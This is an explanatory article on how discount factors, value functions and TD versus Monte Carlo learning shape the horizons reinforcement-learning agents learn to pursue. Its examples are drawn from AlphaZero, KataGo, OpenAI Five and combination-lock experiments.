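# Whether learned value functions and outcome predictors shorten or preserve the horizons an AI agent learns to pursue

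## What a horizon is, and how learning carries a late result back

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This is hard when rewards come late. A chess program gets its result only after the last move, and the move that decided the game may lie forty moves back. *Credit assignment* means tracing a late result to the actions responsible for it, and a *sparse reward* is one that comes rarely, perhaps once at the very end. A single late result carries little information about any one action, so most training methods replace it, usually with a learned prediction of the result, often combined with a rule that counts distant rewards for less. These substitutes largely determine how much of the distant future an agent learns to take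 into account.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how an AI could act like a startup founder, who may wait ten years for a billion-dollar sale and still finds sensible things to do next week. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, answered that the field has understood this for a long time. He explained that a chess program learns a value function that predicts the long-term outcome. When the program takes an opponent's piece, the prediction rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton said the same happens for the founder, whose progress raises the estimated chance of eventual success, "and that rewards the steps along the way."

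*A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the idea in nearly the same terms. It adds that neuroscientists found the brain's dopamine system behaves in much the same way, with a signal that tracks the predicted outcome rather than the outcome itself.

The reward here is a change in a forecast, and final results keep correcting that forecast. If captures of some kind tend to come before defeats, the chess program's forecast stops rising after them. A fixed bonus for every captured piece would never be corrected this way, and the program might learn to collect pieces and lose. Sutton's answer therefore amounts to a strong claim, that learning from one moment to the next can carry a consequence ten years away back to today's action. Researchers have now built enough systems on this principle, from game players to language-model agents, to check the claim case by case.

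### How far the objective looks

An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game, after which training counts no further reward. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode. Many methods also apply a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step it lies in the future:

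G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

One reason to discount is that rewards can add up to infinity in a task that never ends. With γ below 1, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which people call the *effective horizon*. The *half-life*, the number of steps after which a reward counts for half, is about ln 2/(1−γ), or 0.69 times the effective horizon.

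| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.37 |
| 1 | the whole episode | none | 1 |

A reward at the effective horizon still has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and according to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), the agent neglects only rewards far beyond the horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more carefully, as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant discount factor γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, half the weight lies in the next 69 steps and 95 percent in the next 299.

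How much real time a step covers depends on the task. OpenAI trained a program to play the team strategy video game Dota 2. The program acted several times a second, so OpenAI translated γ = 0.998 into a half-life of 46 seconds and γ = 0.9997 into one of five minutes. A founder who makes one decision a day would take about 3,650 steps to reach the sale. At γ = 0.99, the billion dollars is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent on the first day. At γ = 0.999 it is worth $26 million, and at γ = 1 the full billion. Since the value function predicts the discounted return, Sutton's mechanism has almost nothing to carry back at γ = 0.99, however good the predictions are.

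Raising γ also doesn't always make an agent steadily more patient. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent trained at γ = 0.5 goes right because it counts enough of the 50 and too little of the loss that follows. Agents at γ = 0.1 and γ = 1 both go left, the first because it counts too little of the 50 and the second because it counts the loss in full.

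### Waiting for the result, or predicting it

A *value function*, or *critic*, is a learned prediction of the return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. The simplest way to train one is Monte Carlo learning. After the agent finishes an episode, the training program adds up the rewards that followed each state and moves the prediction for that state part of the way toward the total. Because these totals are real outcomes, they are correct on average for the policy that produced them, even when a result comes long after the action that caused it.

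However, these totals are noisy. The total after any one move in a long game mixes that move's effect with luck and the effects of all later moves, so the average may take a great many episodes to settle.

*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* does not wait. After a single step it compares the old prediction with the reward just received plus the new prediction:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The difference δ is the TD error, and training moves V(now) by a fraction of it set by the learning rate. Using a learned prediction in place of the unobserved future is called *bootstrapping*. Each target then contains the randomness of one step instead of a whole episode, but everything after that step depends on the critic's own predictions, which are wrong at the start of training and whose errors can accumulate with distance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the full return as unbiased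 with high variance and the one-step estimate as biased with low variance.

Monte Carlo and TD learning can also reach different conclusions from the same record. Suppose an agent has passed through state B in twenty episodes, of which fifteen ended with a reward of 1 and five with a reward of 0. It reached B through state A only once, in one of the five that failed. Monte Carlo learning, run until it settles, gives A a value of 0, the only result seen from A. TD learning gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. TD has the better answer if B is the same situation however the agent arrived. But if the agent broke something in A and the description of B doesn't show the damage, the Monte Carlo answer is right, and TD learning's value for A leaves out the effect of the damage.

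The TD error trains the policy too. When δ is positive, the step went better than the critic had predicted, and the training program raises the probability of the action just taken; when δ is negative, it lowers it. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a capture raises the critic's forecast from 0.50 to 0.60, then with γ = 1 the capture immediately produces a TD error of 0 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, perhaps thirty moves before any actual reward. *Subjective functions* (2025) gives the formal reason this works. The average TD error after an action equals the action's *advantage*, the amount by which the return expected after it exceeds the return expected from that state in general. With a correct critic, a one-step update therefore reflects every later consequence that the objective counts. This differs from *myopic training*, which reinforces each action only by its immediate reward. Myopic training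 sets γ = 0, which reduces the TD error to r − V(now), so later rewards have no effect on the update.

A second reason for confidence in the mechanism is that, with γ = 1, the TD errors across an episode sum to the final return minus the first prediction, because every prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. A fixed critic therefore cannot create extra credit over an episode as a whole, but it can put the credit on the wrong steps. For example, suppose a founder's forecast jumps after a splashy launch and collapses at the bankruptcy. The errors sum to the right total, but the launch is credited and the last months are blamed until enough failures have trained the critic to predict little from splashy launches.

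### Mixing observed rewards with predictions

Most practical methods sit somewhere between the two extremes. An *n-step return* takes n observed rewards and then a prediction for the rest:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(state after n steps)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the TD target. Once n reaches the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return. Increasing n makes the target depend less on the critic. The largest error in the expected n-step target is at most γⁿ times the critic's largest error. At γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees a reduction of only 1 percent after one step and 63 percent after a hundred. At γ = 1, it guarantees no reduction for any n that stops before the end of the episode.

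Instead of picking one n, a program can average all of them, giving the n-step return a weight proportional to λⁿ⁻¹ for some λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) worked this out for training policies, and the average comes down to a sum of TD errors that fades with distance:

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The sum reduces to the one-step TD error at λ = 0 and to the whole return minus the critic's first prediction at λ = 1. Practitioners often set λ at about 0.95. The critic can still affect the target at λ = 1, because training programs often gather experience in segments shorter than an episode. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that when a segment stops early, the estimate bootstraps the rest of the return from the critic's prediction.

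Both γ and λ reduce the weight of later events, but they affect distant consequences differently. The 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation explains that γ below 1 biases the policy's training however accurate the critic is, while λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. Suppose γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and an action causes something important a hundred steps later. The objective gives that event a weight of 0.37, while the sum of TD errors gives it a weight of 0.002. If the critic has learned to predict the event, the action still gets full credit, because the prediction changes right after the action and the early TD errors include that change. If the critic does not predict the event, the action gets roughly 1/170 of the credit that the objective would assign to it. At these settings, nearly all long-range credit therefore depends on the critic's predictions.

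### Five states and one reward

A small example shows how a late result travels back. An agent moves through states 1 to 5 in order and receives a reward of 10 on leaving state 5, when the episode ends. There are no other rewards, and the agent has no choices to make. The learning rate is 1/2, and all predictions start at 0. Since γ = 1, the correct value of every state is 10.

On the first pass, one-step TD leaves the predictions for states 1 to 4 unchanged. Each of these states gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a predicted value of 0, so δ = 0. State 5 has an error of 10 − 0, and the program moves its prediction halfway, to 5. On the second pass, state 4 leads to a state with a predicted value of 5, so its own prediction rises to 2.5, while state 5's rises from 5 to 7.5. The value then moves back one state per pass.

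| Pass | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Monte Carlo, every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 5 | 8.13 | 9.69 | 9.69 |

Monte Carlo learning raises the values of all five states together, because the same return of 10 follows each one. Under one-step TD, the value of state 1 first rises on pass 5, reaches 5 on pass 9, and is 9.94 after twenty passes. The delay does no lasting harm here, because the value still converges to the correct 10, but it grows with the length of the chain. With a thousand states, the first state's value would not change for 999 passes and would reach half its correct value on pass 1,999.

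Mixtures carry a late result back in far fewer passes. With λ = 0.95 and updates made at the end of the pass, the first pass raises the estimated value of state 1 to 4.07. Replaying the same episode backwards, from state 5 to state 1, also raises it in a single pass, but only to 0.31.

The example favors Monte Carlo learning because nothing in it is random. If the final reward were 10 on half the passes and 0 on the rest, the Monte Carlo predictions would fluctuate with each new result. In a long task with randomness at every step, this noise can hide the effect of any single action.

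### Three horizons, and what can happen to a distant outcome

The chain shows why we need to distinguish three horizons. The *objective horizon* is how far ahead the training objective counts reward. A designer sets it through the discount factor and the episode length. In the chain, it covers all five steps from the start. The *credit horizon* is how far back learning has carried the effect of a result to the actions that caused it. After three passes of one-step TD, it reaches three steps back, although the objective has not changed. The *behavioural horizon* is how far ahead a consequence can be and still lead the trained policy to give something up for it now. It can be measured by offering the policy a choice between 1 now and 10 later, then moving the 10 further off until the policy takes the 1.

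Researchers often use one of these in place of another. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes a horizon as the length of a time step divided by 1 − γ, and uses it as a proxy for the long-term credit assignment that the agent can perform. This is a reasonable upper limit on how far credit is supposed to go, but a designer can raise γ without the critic ever learning to predict that far.

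People also mistake memory for credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) separates the two formally, defining the credit assignment length of a task as the smallest number of future steps after which the best action starts to outperform the alternatives. In its experiments, Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, let agents use information from as many as 1,500 steps earlier but did not improve long-term credit assignment. An agent can remember picking up a key without learning that doing so led to the reward. An agent can also pursue goals much further away than the rewards it learned from, as people seem to do when they pursue goals decades away.

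Training can cut off or weaken a distant outcome's effect on earlier states in the chain. If training treats every attempt as over after three steps, the value of state 1 stays at 0 after any number of passes, and the agent will give up the 10 for even a tiny immediate reward. At γ = 0.9, the value of state 1 settles at 6.56, so an agent offered 7 to stop there will take it, but at γ = 1 it would not.

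The remaining possibility is that something correlated with the outcome *replaces* it. Suppose state 3 now offers two actions. One leads to state 4 and eventually to the reward of 10. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a dead end. The critic's inputs are the same in the dead end as in state 4, so it makes the same prediction, V, for both. The TD error for going on to state 4 is V minus the value of state 3, and the TD error for the dead end is 1 higher, whatever the value of V. One-step training therefore pushes the policy toward the dead end and a return of 1, even though the objective counts the full 10. Monte Carlo returns would have compared 10 with 1 and pushed the policy toward state 4. Checking the critic's average accuracy would not reveal the problem, because V can equal the true average return of the two places throughout training.

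Replacement is also harder to spot from behaviour. An agent whose distant rewards are cut off or weakened takes nearer ones instead, so offering it a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later exposes the problem. But a founder trained on a critic that had come to treat press coverage as a sign of a coming sale might turn down money today, work for years and pass every test of patience while pursuing coverage rather than a sale.

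## Long games: AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

Board games are convenient for checking Sutton's claim because a program can learn them from the final result alone, without anyone deciding what a captured piece is worth. Video games are a harder test because one match can take thousands of decisions. The programs in this section date from the early 1990s to 2019. None is still state of the art, but they are good evidence because their designers published what the programs learned from, the objective's time horizon and, in one case, the effect of changing it.

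### From backgammon to Go

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. The reward was zero until the game ended, and TD learning carried the win or loss back to earlier moves, much as it carried the reward of 10 back through the five-state chain. Tesauro reported in 1994 that the program played at master level, and Sutton told Patel that it beat the world's best players. Sutton considers the later Go program AlphaGo largely the same process at a bigger scale, with a better search.

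The method did less well in chess at first. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) review the attempts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. NeuroChess learned by TD to predict the final outcome and won only 13 percent of its games against GnuChess, a conventional chess program. Beal and Smith used TD learning in self-play to learn piece values from random starting values, almost exactly as Sutton described. KnightCap reached the level of a human master, but its programmers had set the initial piece values by hand and trained it against a strong opponent. All of these programs also relied on alpha-beta search, which looks many moves ahead and assumes that each side will choose its best line.

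Go was harder still. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, therefore learned first from records of human games. DeepMind then trained a value network on self-play games to predict the winner. Because all the positions in a game share one result, the network began to memorize games instead of judging positions, so DeepMind switched to 30 million positions, each from a different game. AlphaZero, in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play and the rules, and the same algorithm learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

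### How AlphaZero learned from whole games

At the end of each game, AlphaZero's training program scores the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It trains one neural network, which takes a position and produces a value v, the forecast of z, along with a probability p for every move. Training minimizes

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pushes the forecast toward the actual result. The middle term pushes the move probabilities toward π, the proportions in which AlphaZero's search examined the moves. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and the constant c controls how strongly it does so.

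The formula has no discount factor. The example wins that Silver and colleagues printed include one of 52 moves and one of 117, and both counted the same. With γ = 0.99 per turn, an agent would prefer a 70 percent chance of winning in 20 turns to an 80 percent chance of winning in 100 turns. On AlphaZero's scale these prospects are worth 0.4 and 0.6 before discounting, and 0.33 and 0.22 after it. So in a game with a single reward at the end, a discount makes the agent willing to accept worse odds to finish sooner. DeepMind's one cut-off was to count chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length as draws, so a win that needed more moves was worth nothing in training.

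AlphaZero's value network uses Monte Carlo learning. The target for its output v is z, the final result of the game, and no prediction enters that target. Sutton was therefore wrong about the value network when he told Patel that AlphaGo waited to see the final outcomes but that "AlphaZero used TD." DeepMind dealt with the noise in game results by collecting many of them. The chess version played 44 million games against itself and trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, so each game's result served as the target for about 65 positions on average.

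Sutton's account better fits how AlphaZero assigns credit to moves. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates as likely, that have scored well so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it stops and takes the network's value v as an estimate of the game's result. The search averages v into the score of every move along the path. If capturing a piece leads to positions with a higher v, the search spends more simulations on the capture, the capture's search probability π rises, and training makes the move more probable. This is the effect Sutton described. AlphaZero learned v from the results of finished games, but used it to train its choice of moves without waiting for those results.

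Later programs kept this arrangement for board games. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) also learned Atari video games, where it did bootstrap. Its value target there combined ten observed rewards with a prediction of the later ones, using a discount factor of γ = 0.997. At fifteen decisions a second, that discount gives an effective horizon of about 22 seconds.

### Material given up for a distant win

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, at one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Sutton, who plays chess, was struck by how AlphaZero gave up pieces for a better position and then stayed behind in material for a long time.

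In one published game, AlphaZero was two pawns down after move 15 and still two down after move 35. It drew level in the exchanges that followed and won on move 70. In another, it left a knight where Stockfish's king could take it on move 19, and remained at least a knight behind until it captured a rook on move 39.

The sacrifices in these games are better evidence about whether AlphaZero's value network had learned a proxy for winning than about whether AlphaZero would give up a small reward now for a larger one later. AlphaZero never received any reward for pieces, so losing a pawn did not reduce its reward. Having more pieces is the obvious proxy for winning in chess, and a value network that only counted pieces would have rated the positions after these sacrifices lower. AlphaZero's network rated them highly enough for the search to choose them, and the wins came dozens of moves later.

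Search contributed to this play, since it can follow a forcing line to its end. But it cannot follow every line for twenty moves by each side, so the judgement that giving up a knight would eventually help had to come largely from the learned values. Silver and colleagues chose the example games, all of which AlphaZero won, so the games only illustrate its style, and the match score is better evidence of its strength.

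### Go programs that were certain of winning

A program can predict the outcomes of ordinary games accurately and still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo follows AlphaZero's method, and its value output learns to predict whether the program will win its self-play game. It also has extra outputs that play no part in choosing moves. One predicts which player owns each point on the board, so a single game supplies hundreds of training signals about the state of the game, where AlphaZero gets only a win or a loss. These outputs and other improvements reduced the computation needed for training by several orders of magnitude.

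An adversary learned to beat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy of it, training only on the adversary's own moves. This took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary played Go badly and lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

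For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary's forecasts were less confident and changed much more slowly. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games on a public Go server. The trick worked even when the bot had a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

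More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 82 percent of games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72 percent at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Silver and colleagues had argued that AlphaZero's kind of search copes well with a faulty value network because it averages many forecasts, whose errors tend to cancel, while alpha-beta search passes the largest error up to the decision. But averaging can only cancel errors that differ from one position to the next. If the network misjudges a ring of stones that appears in nearly every position searched, the average is just as wrong.

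Defending against the attack proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three approaches:

- KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but retraining that adversary, with 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence, brought its win rate back up to 92 percent.
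- The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the final defender's computation, won 81 percent of games against it when the defender examined 512 positions per move.
- Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, the type long used for images, with a transformer. That version lost to ring attacks too.

With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause. A value network trained this way learns who wins when both sides play as KataGo does. If neither copy notices that a ring is in danger, the ring survives, its owner may well go on to win, and the network then learns from the game that rings are safe. Monte Carlo targets do not prevent this, because they give the real result of each game, however many moves later it comes, but only for the kind of games that the program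 plays against itself. KataGo's objective covered the whole game and every position was trained on the final result, yet its forecast was still badly wrong about a loss a few dozen moves away.

### OpenAI Five and its discount factor

A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each chess move in training, so a whole game took a few seconds and the result came with little delay. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character or "hero", try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A match lasts around 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained from 2018 to 2019, acted every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times per match. It used no search. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, and it then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

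The table shows the horizon for five settings of γ, calculated with the team's formula, H = T / (1 − γ), where T = 0.133 seconds. It also shows the weight each setting gives to a win 45 minutes away.

| γ | Horizon H | Half-life | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 0.000000000000000003 |
| 0.9993 | 3.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 0.0000007 |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
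| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.04 |
| 0.999963 | 1 hour | 42 minutes | 0.47 |

These were long horizons for the time. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that the longest half-life in the original paper on PPO, its training algorithm, was half a second. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally believed that long horizons would need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns subroutines and chooses between them. OpenAI Five used no such methods. Over its ten months of training, the team raised the horizon from one minute to fourteen.

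### Resuming training with a longer horizon

The most direct test is in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The team copied a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training each copy with a different horizon, keeping one at 180 seconds for comparison. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest settings they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank at the longer horizons. The team concluded that training could assign credit accurately over those spans.

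The result is evidence about the critic because an action and its distant consequences almost never appeared in the same segment of OpenAI Five's training data. The machines that played the games sent their data for training every 256 steps, or 34 seconds. OpenAI had originally waited for complete games, but a game could take up to two hours, and by the time the data arrived the policy had changed so much that the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. An effect that comes six minutes after an action falls about ten segments later, so it can influence the policy's training on that action only through the critic's predictions at the ends of segments.

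In practice, observed rewards had a meaningful effect on an action's credit for even less than 34 seconds. OpenAI set λ at 0.95, so the weight of a TD error in that credit falls to 2 percent after ten seconds. Raising the horizon from three minutes to twelve hardly changes the discounting within those ten seconds. The discount on a reward ten seconds away goes from 0.95 to 0.99. If the critic had been unable to predict minutes ahead, the longer horizons would have made almost no difference to the credit that actions received. But agents trained with longer horizons won more games, so the critic must have been predicting something useful several minutes ahead.

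The team also trained a separate predictor of the match result, which shows more clearly how a result can pass back through predictions. In the last segment of a match, the training label was 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In every earlier segment, the label was the predictor's own estimate at the end of that segment, with no discount. In a 45-minute match, the result therefore had to pass through nearly 80 segments to reach the opening. The team found that the predictor still became fairly accurate and well calibrated. In the first game against OG, its estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning fell at about five minutes, when the human team killed several heroes, and rose to 95 percent at about eighteen minutes, roughly twenty minutes before the end.

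OpenAI also used this predictor to choose heroes. The team computed the predicted win probability from the opening moments for all 4,900,896 ways of drawing two teams from the 17 available heroes, and a drafting program picked the hero with the best predicted result against the strongest replies. In the opening game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after the human side's first choice. The predictor rated the hero Earthshaker unusually low because OpenAI Five had never learned to use one of that hero's main abilities well. As with KataGo, the predictions were for games as this particular agent played them.

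*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) studied how far ahead the policy planned. The researchers trained small networks to read OpenAI Five's recurrent memory, a set of numbers that it updated at every step, and predict events such as which enemy tower a hero was about to help destroy. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against OG, the networks identified the towers in the middle of the map as targets 55 seconds before the team was about to take them.

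The agent in the study had an objective horizon of 14 minutes, but training adjusted its memory through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, at a time. Its 90-second plans therefore reached well beyond anything that training had linked directly, but fell well short of the objective's horizon. The agent may have planned further ahead than this, because the researchers discounted the events they were predicting with a horizon of two minutes, which would have hidden most plans much longer than that. An intention to attack a tower is also weaker evidence of a long behavioural horizon than giving something up to attack it would be.

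There is some evidence that OpenAI Five's agents gave up immediate rewards for later ones. OpenAI reported in 2018 that they passed up gold to group together and attack towers, and repeatedly abandoned the safer part of their own side of the map to take control of the enemy's. Professional players had adopted the same strategy only a few years earlier. However, destroying an outer tower earned its own reward, worth as much to each hero on the team as 375 gold. The agents were trading one reward for a larger one a few minutes later, which a horizon of minutes should produce even if they gave no weight to the final result of the match.

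### What the shaped reward was doing

OpenAI gave the agents a *shaped reward*, which included extra rewards for intermediate achievements that people think lead to winning. A win added 5 to each hero's reward, a death subtracted 1, a unit of gold added 0.006, and destroying an enemy barracks added 6. Heroes become more powerful and collect more of everything as a match goes on, so OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play.

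At γ = 0.9997, a certain win 45 minutes away was worth about 0.012 at the start of a match, the same as two units of gold to a hero keeping its own earnings. Even at the final 14-minute horizon, it was worth only about 33 units. The objective therefore gave the agents very little direct incentive to win until the match was well under way. Early actions were linked to the final result mostly through OpenAI's choice of what to reward. The experiment with longer horizons shows that credit can propagate over minutes between frequent rewards, but it leaves open whether credit could have propagated from the result of a match back to its start.

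The shaped reward also failed to track winning in at least one case. While debugging, a team member found that setting a group of 128 learned parameters to zero made the agent beat its previous version about 55 percent of the time, but the shaped reward stayed about the same. The team thought training had never found the change because nothing in the objective favoured it.

The experiment also started from a skilled agent, because the team expected long-range planning only in agents that already played well. The result therefore does not show whether a beginner could learn at a 12-minute horizon. In the original training run, increasing the horizon from six minutes to fourteen seems to have mattered little, and the team later listed it among the changes that had not been important. OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game, raising its horizon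 only from three minutes to six. Rerun used about a fifth of the computation and beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98 percent of games. It benefited from settings the team had spent ten months working out, so the comparison is not a clean test of horizon length. Most practitioners still choose shorter discount horizons than OpenAI did, because a critic's errors can grow as it predicts further ahead.

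OpenAI also tried removing the shaped rewards. In the simpler one-against-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly. It reached a semi-professional level, with a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent with shaped rewards. For the full game, the team ran a small-scale version of the same test with a one-hour horizon, at which a win 45 minutes away keeps about half its weight. That agent needed much more experience than the shaped agent to reach a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat OG 254.

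The team watched the agent's matches and thought that it had learned to coordinate fights near the end but played less effectively at the beginning. This pattern is expected if credit for the result spreads backwards from the final minutes. The objective weighted the opening almost as heavily as the ending, so the weak openings suggest that credit had not yet spread that far back, at least in a run of that size.

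## The combination lock: how errors in a critic grow with distance

It is hard to check a critic's long-range predictions in Dota 2, because nobody can calculate the true value of an opening position. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called the *combination lock*, where the true values can be calculated. The lock has H states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent one state forward and the other returns it to the start. The researchers assign these actions at random when they create the lock. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

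The correct value of the right action is minus the number of steps left. A wrong action wastes a step and sends the agent back to the start. If the end is 4,096 steps away, the right first action is worth −4,096 and the wrong one −4,097. The critic has to rank the two actions correctly in every state, because an agent that consistently picks the wrong action in one state keeps returning to the start and never opens the lock.

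The researchers trained the critics by *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. The records covered both actions in every state evenly, so exploration did not affect the results.

### One step against sixty-four

The critics used Q-learning, a form of TD learning that predicts a value for each action in each state. One-step Q-learning trains a prediction toward the next reward plus the critic's highest prediction for the next state. The 64-step version uses the next 64 rewards plus the critic's highest prediction for the state that follows them. Both versions have the same correct values to learn, but in a lock of 4,096 states, information about the end must pass through about 4,096 predictions to reach the start with one-step targets, and only 64 with 64-step targets.

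Park and colleagues gave each version the kind of data that suited it and trained it for five million updates, on locks from 256 to 4,096 states long. As the locks got longer, the success rate of one-step learning fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, meaning their predictions matched their own training targets about equally well. But the one-step critic's predictions were much further from the correct values, and within a single lock their error grew with distance from the end.

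A good critic and a bad one therefore had similar training losses. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the training targets improved the one-step critic little or not at all, while the 64-step critic did much better with the default network. The researchers could not rule out that a far larger network with a very low learning rate would eventually solve the long locks with one-step targets, but they claim that the computation and tuning needed scale poorly with the horizon.

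### Why small errors add up

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derived a simple law for this growth. Consider a fixed sequence of states with no randomness and γ = 1. Let Q(t) be the critic's prediction at step t, let r(t) be the next reward, and let e(t) be the amount by which the prediction disagrees with its one-step target:

e(t) = Q(t) − r(t) − Q(t+1)

This is the TD error with its sign reversed. The correct value at step t equals r(t) plus the correct value at step t+1, so subtracting the correct values from both predictions gives

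(value error at t) = e(t) + (value error at t+1)

The same equation applies at t+1, t+2 and so on. If the critic knows the value of the final state exactly, the chain ends with an error of zero, and what remains is

value error at t = e(t) + e(t+1) + … + e(H−1)

The value error at a state is the sum of all the one-step errors after it. This holds for any critic at any moment, however its training went.

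The size of the sum depends on how the one-step errors relate to one another. Xu and colleagues assume that they average zero, have the same typical size in every state and for every H, and are only weakly correlated. The sum then behaves like a random walk, in which steps in opposite directions partly cancel, and the typical value error at the start is

√(H × TD loss)

where the TD loss is the average squared one-step error. With a typical one-step error of 0.1, the TD loss is 0.01. The error at the start is then √2.56 = 1.6 in a lock of 256 steps and √40.96 = 6.4 in one of 4,096 steps. The training loss is identical in the two cases.

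An error of 6.4 is over six times the gap between the right and wrong actions in the lock's first state. Such an error doesn't always lead to a wrong choice, because an error that both predictions share leaves their order unchanged. The falling success rates suggest that the trained networks' errors differed enough between the two actions to reverse that order.

If the one-step errors all have the same sign, the total error grows in proportion to H. An error of 0.1 per step adds up to about 26 over 256 steps and 410 over 4,096. The errors can share a sign when a network's predictions shrink toward zero while every reward is negative, since each prediction is then slightly too high. A critic that stores a separate number for each state and trains until those numbers stop changing has no one-step errors left, which is why the five-state chain ended at the correct value of 10. Neural networks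 keep some error because states share parameters and because training stops before the errors vanish.

In the researchers' lock experiment, the one-step critic's error on clean data grew about a thousandfold from H = 512 to H = 4,096, far more than the factor of √8, or about 2.8, that the random-walk rule predicts. Even errors that always had the same sign would give only a factor of 8, so the one-step errors must have been much larger in the longer locks.

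Slow learning may be part of the reason. Programs of this kind usually compute their targets from a lagging copy of the critic. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, the copy moved 0.5 percent of the way toward the current critic at each update, so it lagged by about 200 updates. If the lock runs used the same rate, passing a value back through 4,096 states would take roughly 820,000 of the million updates in total. Some of the measured error could then arise because the value had barely reached the earliest states, as in the early passes through the five-state chain.

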